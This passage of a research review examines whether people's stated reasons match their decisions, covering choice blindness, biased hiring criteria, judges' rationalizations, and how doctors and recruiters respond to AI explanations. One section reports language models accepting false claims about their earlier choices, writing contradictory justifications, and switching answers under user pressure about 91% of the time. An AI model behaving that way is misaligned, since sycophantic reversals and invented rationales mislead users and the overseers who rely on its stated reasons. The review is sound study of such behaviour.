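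This makes it hard to say how many people in the original experiment were unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues gave participants five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice. They also included more swaps, and people objected more often as the swaps accumulated. They acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to a card trick performed in person. Still, other studies also suggest that immediate objections understate awareness. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), a replication with 32 people in Singapore, participants flagged 17% of swaps at the time, but three-quarters of them had reported a problem by the end of the initial questions.

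Evidence also suggests that some people really were unaware of the swap. *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) found that, in a later memory test, people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Politeness alone would not explain that, although some people may have changed their minds when they saw the other picture.

People change their minds more easily when their preference was weak. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, and participants in the moral survey corrected more reversals of strongly held views. Wu's workers probably had many weak preferences, since they agreed with the preferences already recorded for those pairs only 56% of the time. But participants in the moral survey still failed to correct 31% of reversals when they had given the most extreme rating,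 and in the first face-choice group of 2013, people who received their own choice picked the same face again 93% of the time.

### Language models and false attributions

Developers also use language models instead of people to compare answers, so Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and gave its reasons. In the next message, the user calmly told the model that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate.

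Nine of the models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose one answer and called the other unhelpful and repetitive. When the user said it had preferred the rejected answer, the model praised that answer as focused and clear. This happened only once in 100 trials, but the two rationales contradicted each other and both read like genuine assessments.

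In another version, the model's first reply gave its choice without any reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu's abstract presents a rise of this size as the general result, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six models continued to object almost every time.

Wu concludes that some models detect a false claim by comparing it with their earlier text, and do this less well when there is less text to compare. But even the short reply stated which answer the model had chosen, so DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed to object. It may instead have gone along with the user when nothing in its earlier reply argued against the other answer.

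Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this test the user correctly stated the model's choice, but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable results switched at a median rate of 91.4%. This switching was a change of decision, whereas the false attribution test measured whether models would accept an incorrect account of a decision already made. Because the user always favored the answer the model had rejected, switching this often cannot have depended much on which answer was better, though some switching might be reasonable when two answers are close.

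Neither test closely matches the experiments on people. Wu's workers had to rely on memory because their original choice had disappeared from the screen, while the models could reread theirs. Workers with a written record would probably have objected more often too, so the nine models that resisted the false claim did not necessarily know more about their own decisions than people do.

A closer equivalent is to alter the record of the model's answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with an easy task, asking a model which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its real answer in place, so it did not simply repeat whatever answer appeared under its name.

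On harder questions, though, seeing an earlier answer made a model more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it a chance to reconsider, often with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. This is a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favor an option because one has already chosen it. When the researchers attributed the earlier answer to a different model, the bias disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about a third of the time whether or not the answer was visible.

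The label "your answer" therefore affected the model's next decision, much as people's belief that they had chosen a face affected their later choices. But Kumaran and colleagues recorded answers and confidence, not reasons, so their results do not show whether a model would also write a justification for an answer falsely attributed to it.

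## Recruiters and judges who change the stated criterion and keep the outcome

Recruiters and judges explain their own decisions, unlike participants in the choice blindness experiments, who explained an outcome that someone else had arranged. They can usually choose among several respectable criteria. A recruiter who prefers one applicant can cite experience if that applicant has more of it, and education if not. To detect this, an experimenter has to show different groups the same applications with one detail swapped and compare the groups' reasons. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

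### Education or experience

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) describes six experiments of this kind. In one, male participants played the manager of a construction company who had to fill a senior post. Of the two strongest candidates, one had more education and the other more experience. Some participants learned that the more educated candidate was a man and the more experienced one a woman. Others learned the reverse, and a control group saw only initials.

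| What participants knew | Chose the more educated candidate | Ranked education above experience |
|---|---|---|
| Initials only | 76% | 48% |
| The man had more education | 75% | 50% |
| The woman had more education | 43% | 22% |

Each explanation would have looked sensible on its own, since a construction company may well value experience. Only a comparison of the explanations shows that education seemed less important to these men when a woman had more of it.

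Whether their decisions stayed the same depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "hired the man", he was the more popular choice whichever credentials he had, and mainly the stated criterion changed, which is close to a reasons-only shift. If the outcome is "hired the more educated candidate", both the decisions and the reasons changed. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the first description, while one checking whether managers apply the company's official criteria needs the second. Credentials still had some effect, because the man was chosen 75% of the time when he had more education and at most 57% of the time when he had more experience.

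In other experiments in the series, participants made a college admissions choice between a Black applicant and a white one. One had better grades, and the other had taken more advanced courses. Participants tended to prefer the Black applicant, whose race was not their own, and to give more weight to whichever strength that applicant had. So people can adjust their criteria this way without any hostility to a minority.

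Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, meaning specious reasoning that makes a questionable choice look principled, and they argue that it persuades the people who do it as well as their audience. A follow-up, *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), supports part of this claim. It found that participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it. It also found that the justifications arose while participants were still evaluating the candidates, so they were not just excuses prepared afterwards.

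This complicates the charge that the stated reason is false. A male evaluator who comes to think experience matters more while reading the woman's résumé may really choose based on experience. The factor he cites did help produce the decision, but his explanation leaves out that he would have weighed experience differently if the male candidate had been the one without it.

People can also keep using a criterion after the choice it was meant to justify. Norton, Vandello and colleagues (2007), in *Colorblindness and Diversity*, found that white participants were more likely than others to reuse their earlier criteria in later decisions. Defending a swapped photograph had a similar effect on later choices.

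### Criteria fixed in advance

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tried to determine whether the shifting criterion influences the choice. They asked participants to evaluate male and female applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied which profile belonged to a man.

Participants rated education as more important when the man had it, at about 8.3 against 7.1 on an 11-point scale. They even thought being family-oriented mattered more for the job when the male applicant was family-oriented. They saw the same strengths in men and women with the same file, but their idea of what a good police chief needs changed. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria toward the female applicant's strengths.

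In a further experiment, some participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and among them the discrimination disappeared. If the criteria had no influence on the decision, these participants could still have favored the man and found some other justification. Uhlmann and Cohen conclude that bias in how people construct their criteria helps cause discrimination. Drawing up criteria may also have made participants more careful, or made them want to look consistent, in which case the content of the criteria mattered less than having stated some.

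The timing of a rationale matters to an auditor. Criteria that a recruiter recorded before seeing the applicants can rule out some choices, whereas a recruiter who writes them afterwards can pick criteria to justify almost any choice. Even so, a recruiter who already knows who will apply can write the criteria around a favorite, and one who has committed to "leadership" can still be generous in judging who has it.

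The evidence for advance commitment is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Later hiring experiments do not reliably find a preference for men, and some find one for women. A new study with the same résumés might therefore find no bias for commitment to remove, and so provide little evidence about whether it works.

### Two generals and one point of law

Judges often have to defend their rulings in writing. They also swear to put aside their feelings about the people before them, as Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) point out in *Heart Versus Head*. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting war crimes by sending ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed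 group in Bosnia that he knew was committing them. The only question on appeal was whether the law required such help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help was not, so he had to be acquitted if the law required it.

The judges had 50 minutes to read the documents, rule and summarize their reasons. The researchers randomly varied the general and the precedent, an earlier ruling by the same court. One general, Borislav Vuković, was a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The other, Ante Horvat, was a Croat who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. These differences had no legal bearing on guilt, and the two men had given the same kinds of help. The precedent was either Vasiljević, which contained a passing definition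 that favored the defense, or Šainović, which discussed the question at length and rejected the defense's view.

The study's *Online Appendix* prints every judge's ruling and reasons. The numbers of convictions upheld were as follows:

| Defendant | Precedent favoring the defense | Precedent favoring the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
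| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The choice of general made a difference of 45 percentage points, and the precedent made almost none. Law professors the researchers surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

Three judges seem to have entered the wrong ruling, since they recorded a reversal and then argued for upholding the conviction. With these entries corrected, 9 of 17 judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 14 of 15 upheld Vuković's. A gap that large, 40 points, would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the general made no difference. However, the two generals differed in nationality, remorse and later career, and the prosecution's brief against Vuković also ended with an extra paragraph calling for a strong statement, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

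The finding about precedent is much less certain. With 14 judges in one group and 18 in the other, the 95% interval for the effect of precedent runs from about −37 to +31 points, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.

Twenty of the judges discussed the precedent in their reasons, and half of those followed it. None gave the general's character as a ground for the ruling. Only one opinion alluded to it, when a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over."

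So the general changed the rulings without appearing in the reasons, a decision-only shift. The precedent mostly changed the reasons rather than the rulings, as the Vuković opinions show best. When the precedent favored the defense, six of the eight judges upheld his conviction anyway. Four of the six explained the precedent away and the other two did not mention it. When it favored the prosecution, all seven judges upheld the conviction and five said they were following it. The judges could also borrow arguments from the briefs. The prosecution complained in its brief that the defense had taken the Vasiljević passage out of context, and one judge used the same phrase in an opinion.

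This need not involve bad faith. Vasiljević mentioned specific direction only while contrasting two kinds of liability, whereas Šainović had examined the question and answered it. A judge who cared only about the law could reasonably discount Vasiljević and follow Šainović. But such a judge would have upheld the conviction under either precedent, so "I followed Šainović" would be a sound justification but would reveal little about what decided the case.

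The Horvat opinions are harder to explain this way. Eleven judges had a precedent that rejected the only argument Horvat's lawyers made, yet five of them reversed his conviction. One called the legal question open. Another held that specific direction was an element of the offense after all, because it was evident in the facts of most earlier cases. Two accepted that the law did not require it but found that Horvat's help had not contributed enough to the crimes, an argument his lawyers had not made. Any of these reasons may have persuaded the judge who wrote it. They look suspicious only because seven judges with the same precedent all upheld the conviction of a general who had done the same things.

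### Larger samples and other courts

Later work suggests that 45 points was an overestimate, or at least specific to those judges. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports results on the same case from 299 judges in seven countries. They upheld Vuković's conviction nine points more often than Horvat's, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.06). That total includes the American judges, so the gap among the others was probably only five or six points.

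Outside the United States, Spamann and colleagues added a third precedent that favored the defense and concerned exactly the same facts. Judges given this precedent upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent favored the prosecution, a difference that could be chance. The confidence interval for the precedent effect extends to an odds ratio of 4, enough to raise a rate of 70% to 90%, so the researchers seem to go too far in describing even its upper limit as small. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was 11 points, which could also be chance. A citation may therefore be weak evidence that a precedent affected the decision, but these data cannot establish that.

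*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) is the clearest failure to replicate the effect. In a preregistered experiment, 61 federal judges spent 50 minutes on a car accident case. The researchers found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did. This may be because a car accident arouses weaker feelings than a general who wishes more of his enemies had died.

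Results can also depend on who takes part. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite law schools in the same experiment. The judges' decisions varied with sympathy and not with the law, and the students' decisions did the reverse. The two groups' written reasons also differed. The results of the hiring experiments may likewise not hold for real managers, because the participants were only playing that role.

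Chinese judges showed the opposite pattern from American judges, who cited a precedent that did not detectably affect their decisions. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found in *Precedents and Chinese Judges* that precedent seemed to influence their rulings considerably. According to computer logs, the judges spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and typically opened the cases first, yet they rarely mentioned the cases in their reasons. In both countries, the reasons followed local rules about what a judge may properly say. The Chinese result calls for some caution because it comes from 47 judges in one of the seven countries studied, and an effect can appear in one country by chance.

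Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, asked how judges justify a ruling after something improper has influenced it. In experiments with serving Chinese judges, factors outside the law swayed the rulings, as they had in earlier studies. Liu and Li found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize the biased rulings. The American opinions in Horvat's favor suggest how much room judges have to do this, since a judge who cannot get around a rule can often find that the facts do not satisfy it.

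Rationalization is difficult to spot from a single opinion because a judge who rationalizes uses the same techniques as a careful and unbiased one. Liu and Li could identify the bias only because they had controlled what the judges saw.

### What an opinion is for

Many lawyers would reply that an opinion is supposed to justify a ruling, not to describe the judge's psychology. The losing party and the higher courts need to know whether the law supports the outcome, and they can check that without knowing how the judge reached it. Some judges are open about reaching the result first. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* quotes a 2017 interview in which Richard Posner, a newly retired federal appeals judge, said that he first asked what a sensible resolution of the dispute would be and only then checked whether a precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way.

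This is a sound defense of individual opinions. The merit of the argument that the statute does not require specific direction does not depend on whether its author disliked Vuković. But accepting the defense means that opinions cannot be used as evidence that judges treat defendants alike. When the law allows two results and sympathy decides which one a defendant gets, every opinion may be competent, and an appeals court that reads them one at a time will find nothing to correct.

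The defense also applies less well to the experiment than to a real court. The invitation letter told the federal judges that the study aimed to learn about the process of legal reasoning. Most of them still wrote as judges normally do, perhaps out of habit.

Having to write a justification before deciding may restrain a judge's thinking, even if the justification doesn't describe that thinking. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, gave Chinese judges a case about a poor man who had injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to the hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Some judges wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, and the others gave the verdict first. Those who wrote their reasons first kept closer to the law. In a later article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu tested judges with material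 designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding.

These results resemble the effect of fixing hiring criteria in advance, but the judges already knew all about the parties when they began to write, so they could have privately chosen a verdict and then written reasons to fit it. The content of the reasons may not have restrained them, either. In two other experiments, Liu found similar effects when judges read arguments in more formal legal language, and when they first answered a question about a legal definition that was irrelevant to the case. Liu proposes that formality prompts people to deliberate, which would explain all of these findings even if written reasons have no special role.

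Experiments by the legal scholar Ori Katz, summarized in *Judicial Decision Making*, support the same conclusion. Judges who wrote justifications relied more on legal norms and less on their own sense of fairness. That is not always an improvement, but it means that a duty to give reasons can change decisions even if the reasons are a poor record of how they were made.

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, report that judges at a court in Shenzhen first reach an initial decision, then use a language model to generate reasoning that supports it, and finally revise that reasoning into the judgment. The draft is a post-hoc rationale for a decision the model did not make. A weak draft may still lead a judge to reconsider. But in Liu's experiments, the judges who gave their verdicts first strayed further from the law, even though they had to write the reasons themselves.

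## Doctors, lenders and other overseers shown an AI's reasons

The Shenzhen judges decide first and then ask a language model for reasons. Most decision-support software gives advice first, often with reasons, and a human overseer then accepts, changes or rejects it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those for lending and recruitment. In theory, the reasons help overseers recognize bad advice. Researchers often test this by asking overseers whether the reasons were useful, but that only works if overseers can tell whether the reasons helped them.

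### Intensive care doctors choosing a dose

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' opinions of an AI's explanations with the doses they prescribed. The researchers gave 86 intensive care doctors the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts don't agree on the best doses for such patients, so the researchers measured how much prescriptions changed rather than whether they were correct.

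Each doctor saw 16 patients, the first four for practice. For each of the other twelve, the doctor saw the patient's record in one of four conditions: alone, with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with doses suggested by an AI, or with the AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

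The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. Its explanation, a simple kind of feature attribution, listed the five features on which the patient was closest to their group's average. This list showed why the AI had put the patient in that group, but not why patients in that group should receive those doses.

| What the doctor saw besides the record | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
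|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| The AI's doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| The AI's doses and five features | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

These are differences from what doctors prescribed with the record alone. They were statistically significant in both AI conditions but not when doctors saw their colleagues' doses. The averages ignore direction, so 50 ml/h more and 50 ml/h less both count as a shift of 50. Because doctors disagree with one another, such an average will show some shift even if a display has no effect. The 70 ml/h for colleagues' doses gives a rough idea of how large that shift can be.

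Adding the explanation did not change prescriptions more than the AI's advice alone did. The gap between 90 and 85 ml/h is small compared with the spread in each condition (standard deviations of 83 and 60). But the researchers used ordinary tests for differences, so they cannot rule out a modest effect. Doctors also spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they may have only glanced at it.

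Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations had been from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave an average of 1.97 and doctors in training gave 2.22. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor had followed the AI's explained advice. Doctors' general attitudes to AI, surveyed beforehand, did not significantly predict how closely they followed it either. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

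A hospital should certainly not use such ratings to predict whether doctors will follow an AI, but the ratings are weaker evidence that the doctors were wrong about what had influenced them. An explanation can be useful because it exposes bad advice, and a doctor who valued it for that reason would rate it highly and follow the AI less. A doctor can also adopt the suggested dose without reading the explanation, so following the advice doesn't show that the explanation had any influence. Measuring its influence on one doctor would require that doctor's prescriptions for the same patient with and without the explanation, but each doctor saw a given patient in only one condition.

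The study also asked doctors to rate the explanations but not to say why they had chosen a particular dose, so the results cannot show whether explanations changed doctors' stated reasons without changing their decisions. They test whether doctors' opinions of an explanation match their behavior. The researchers acknowledge that they saw only self-reports and final prescriptions, and they suggest using interviews and asking doctors to think aloud to learn more about how they decide.

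Several doctors commented that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, but the list could still have accurately described how the software grouped the patient. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this creates a problem for designers. An AI may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors don't see, but a faithful description of those patterns may not convince them.

### Where overseers look

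In a follow-up study, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while they worked. The doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor. A large screen then showed an AI's suggested doses with four explanations, and the doctors could revise their prescriptions. The researchers had invented the suggested doses, which were dangerously high or low in two of each doctor's six cases.

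One explanation again listed the most important features. The others gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the advantage of the suggested dose over alternatives, and the three training examples that had most influenced the software.

Because the doctors prescribed twice, the researchers could measure the advice's influence on each decision. They divided the change in a doctor's dose by the change that would have brought it into line with the AI:

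influence = (final dose − first dose) / (suggested dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 ml/h, saw a suggestion of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5.

Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when its suggestion was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the difference came from looking at the suggested doses. Their eyes rested on an explanation an average of 94 times in dangerous cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm. The explanations could hardly have revealed the danger, because the researchers used the same ones for safe and dangerous doses.

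These doctors liked the explanations more than the doctors in the first study did, rating them 3.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, and how much they looked did not correlate with how much the advice influenced them. With one pair of values per doctor, a correlation among 19 doctors has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations affected the doses.

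In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 staff at a German hospital to accept or decline an AI's suggestions for improving a shift schedule. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, and the rest were nurses. Everyone saw six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were short phrases, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

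Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, or 72 and 71 of 96. Their confidence in their decisions did not detectably change either. But the median share of viewing time they spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share they spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants used the explanations as reassurance and checked less themselves. That would be worrying, because the schedule is where a planner could spot a mistake. However, the explanations also added text to the list of suggestions, and reading it takes time. Participants might also have learned what to look for from a phrase like "reduction of overstaffing", and so checked the schedule faster. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by attaching reassuring explanations to some bad suggestions and seeing whether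 people accepted more of them.

In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they felt more willing to act on the advice. Yet questionnaires completed after using each version showed no significant difference in trust, user experience or how well the system explained itself. Three participants had missed the explanations entirely.

With only 16 participants, the acceptance result is imprecise. If each person's two totals were moderately correlated (0.5), the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more. People may also have accepted different suggestions in the two versions, even though the totals were similar. The researchers asked participants to think aloud, but they analyzed the recordings for themes such as trust and usability and did not compare participants' reasons for accepting or declining advice in the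 two versions. The study therefore shows that people can welcome explanations and look at them without accepting more advice, but it does not show whether their reasons changed.

### Written reasons for calling the Coast Guard

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, collected written reasons from people they had randomly assigned to different displays. Goal recognition means working out from someone's actions what they are trying to do. The 280 participants saw maps of ships' movements in eight scenarios. They estimated how likely each ship was to be heading for each of three ports, and how likely it was to be doing something illegal that required the Coast Guard to intercept it.

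One group saw only the map, and a second also saw an AI's predictions. A third saw the predictions with the evidence that best supported them. The fourth got this evidence and a counterfactual explanation, which described what the ship would have done with a different goal. In the last scenario, participants also justified their decision in writing.

The researchers sorted 244 usable justifications by theme. In every group, people mainly cited the evidence that favored their own conclusion. Those who had seen explanations more often also mentioned evidence against the alternatives, even if they had seen no counterfactuals. People who had seen the AI's predictions often began by agreeing or disagreeing with them. One wrote that the Coast Guard should intercept a ship because "the intention to hide was above 50 percent", a figure from the AI.

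The displays affected how accurately people predicted the ship's destination. People who saw only the AI's predictions did worse than those with no AI, and adding the full explanations to the predictions made people more accurate. But the four groups were almost equally accurate on the Coast Guard decision (p = 0.98).

The Coast Guard result looks like a change in stated reasons without a change in decisions, but the evidence is weak for both. Alshehri and colleagues report no significance test for the differences in people's reasons. Some of those differences were inevitable, because people who had not seen the AI's predictions could not mention them. For decisions, the researchers compared accuracy, which can stay the same when choices change. The accuracy scores also covered eight scenarios, while the justifications came from one.

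A better comparison would take the reasons and the interception estimates from the same scenario and include only the three groups that saw the AI's predictions. It would also need enough people to rule out a meaningful difference in the estimates.

People who received explanations took significantly longer than the other groups, so they probably did not ignore the explanations. The researchers suspect the Coast Guard task was too demanding because people had to consider several kinds of suspicious behavior at once. This might explain why the explanations helped with destinations and not with interceptions, but the experiment did not test it.

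Some justifications are better evidence of independent checking than others. A participant who repeats the AI's figure for "intention to hide" may have relied on it or may have found it a convenient thing to write. Another participant wrote that no interception was necessary and that the AI was wrong to say a ship had entered a prohibited area, because the ship had avoided it. That participant cannot have copied the objection from the AI and had probably compared its claim with the map, though the comparison may not have settled the decision.

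### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied a much larger group of professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Each made 12 choices about whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

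About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "fair" model that did not. The display graded each of a candidate's characteristics from two minuses to two pluses, and gave an overall grade. With the discriminatory model, a recruiter could see that a candidate had gained marks for being a man or lost them for being a woman. The researchers had also warned these participants that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

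Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, but neither kind influenced them much. Even when the AI most strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the advice had so little effect, a dislike of discriminatory advice would have been hard to detect.

The advice still affected whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favor women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model. The discriminatory model, which favored men and Germans, shifted choices against women and Italians. People can follow two advisers equally often and still make different choices, because the advisers recommend different people.

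*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the project, compares these choices with what participants said about them. Participants who had used the discriminatory model rated it about as fair as others rated the fair one. People who said they had relied on the AI were not detectably more likely to follow it. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as an apparent lack of insight into one's own decisions, though they note that some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The comparison is also statistically weak, because when people make 12 choices each and follow advice only slightly more often than chance, even accurate reports of reliance will be only weakly related to behavior.

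Participants were better at describing what they looked for in applicants. Before choosing, they said how important each characteristic was and which type of applicant they preferred. Among those without AI, these statements predicted choices on nationality, age, income and interview score, but not detectably on gender or education. Morris and colleagues likewise found that people can often report the weight they give to listed attributes. But the researchers showed participants a summary of their stated preferences before they chose, which may have encouraged some to act consistently with it.

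The researchers later interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, seven of whom also joined group workshops. Interviewees said their job was to represent their employer, and they put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially when assessing qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI's advice.

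Loyalty to an employer could explain why participants followed the fair and discriminatory models equally often, but not why they followed both so little. In the experiment, it was in the employer's interest to choose people who would perform well, and the models were better at this than the participants. Bankers with the discriminatory model got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got 120 by always taking its advice. Participants without AI did no better than if they had picked applicants at random.

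The interviewees' confidence in their own judgment is a more convincing explanation for why people followed the AI's advice at a low rate, although the results give little support for that confidence. Interviewees may well do better in their real jobs, where they can meet applicants and learn more than six facts about them. They were often talking about those jobs, so their statements could be true of that work and still not explain what people did in the experiment.

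The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short public summary of the project, does not make this distinction. It says professionals often put the company before fairness, but the evidence is what a few of them said in interviews and workshops. The interviews also can't show whether the two models led people to give different reasons, because the interviewers discussed both models with participants and did not compare the reasons of randomly assigned groups. The project therefore provides evidence about self-reports and about choices, but it does not test whether explanations change people's stated reasons without changing their decisions.

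### What ratings, interviews, written reasons and gaze can reveal

Ratings are easy to collect and compare across large groups. They can show whether people want an explanation and find it clear, which matters to anyone who hopes they will use the software. But a single rating at the end of a session covers many decisions, and people may have found the explanations helpful for some and misleading for others. It would be more useful to ask people after each decision how much the explanation had changed it. If a doctor chose a dose both before and after seeing the explanation, researchers could compare the doctor's answer with the actual change in dose. They would need to show the AI's suggestion before the first choice and the explanation after it, to tell which of the two had changed the doctor's mind.

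Interviews can uncover considerations that a form would miss. In the Joint Research Centre study, an Italian banker thinking aloud as she compared a German man with an Italian woman said that gender didn't tell her much, but that the German might earn more because working conditions were probably better in Germany. If she had ticked "income" on a form, an auditor would not have known that she was partly inferring it from nationality. Her comments do not prove that this inference decided her choice, but researchers could test whether it did, for example by showing her applicants with the same income and different nationalities.

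As Ericsson and Simon argued, such comments are most informative when people make them during the decision. But thinking aloud adds mental effort and can change how someone approaches the task. Interviewers can also prompt the answers they get. In the nurse scheduling study, one participant said the explanations had improved trust in the AI, but only after the interviewer asked whether they had. A dozen or so interviews are also too few to estimate how a display changes the reasons people give.

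Researchers can collect thousands of written justifications, each tied to a particular decision, from people who saw different displays, and check them against what was on the screen. A loan reviewer who mentions something that appears only in the explanation must have read at least part of it or heard about it elsewhere. A reviewer who points out an error in the explanation has probably examined the application too. Neither justification shows that the stated reason affected the decision, since people can read an explanation carefully after they have made up their minds. Having to write a justification may also change the decision, as it seemed to do with judges, so results from people who must give reasons may not apply to those who only click "approve".

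Eye tracking does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. It is most useful for ruling out an explanation's influence on a decision. If a planner never looked at the explanation, its content cannot have affected the decision, whatever the planner says afterwards. A long look is much weaker evidence that the explanation did affect the decision. People may look at an explanation for a long time because they find it persuasive, because they disagree with it or because it is badly written, and a paragraph takes longer to read than a chart.

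Even a correlation between looking and agreeing would not show which caused the other. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a spatial reasoning task, in which people who spent more of their time looking at an AI's recommendation agreed with it more. Studying the recommendation may have persuaded them, but people who already meant to follow the AI would also have had good reason to look at what it recommended.

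## Experiments in which explanations did change decisions

The intensive care doctors prescribed similar doses whether or not they saw an explanation, but in several other experiments, people followed an AI more often when it gave reasons. These experiments mostly recorded people's decisions and not their stated reasons, so they do not show whether the explanations changed those reasons too.

### Predicting which students would drop out

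Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analyzed predictions by 283 people about whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants looked at a table of a student's grades, finances and family background, made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. They did this for 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a feature attribution, shown as colored highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

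Participants switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with their first prediction, and changed their minds less than 1% of the time when it agreed. Adding a bar chart to the AI's suggestion multiplied the odds of switching by 4.9 and adding text multiplied them by 6.5, while highlighting had no clear effect. Odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so if 36% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to about 79%.

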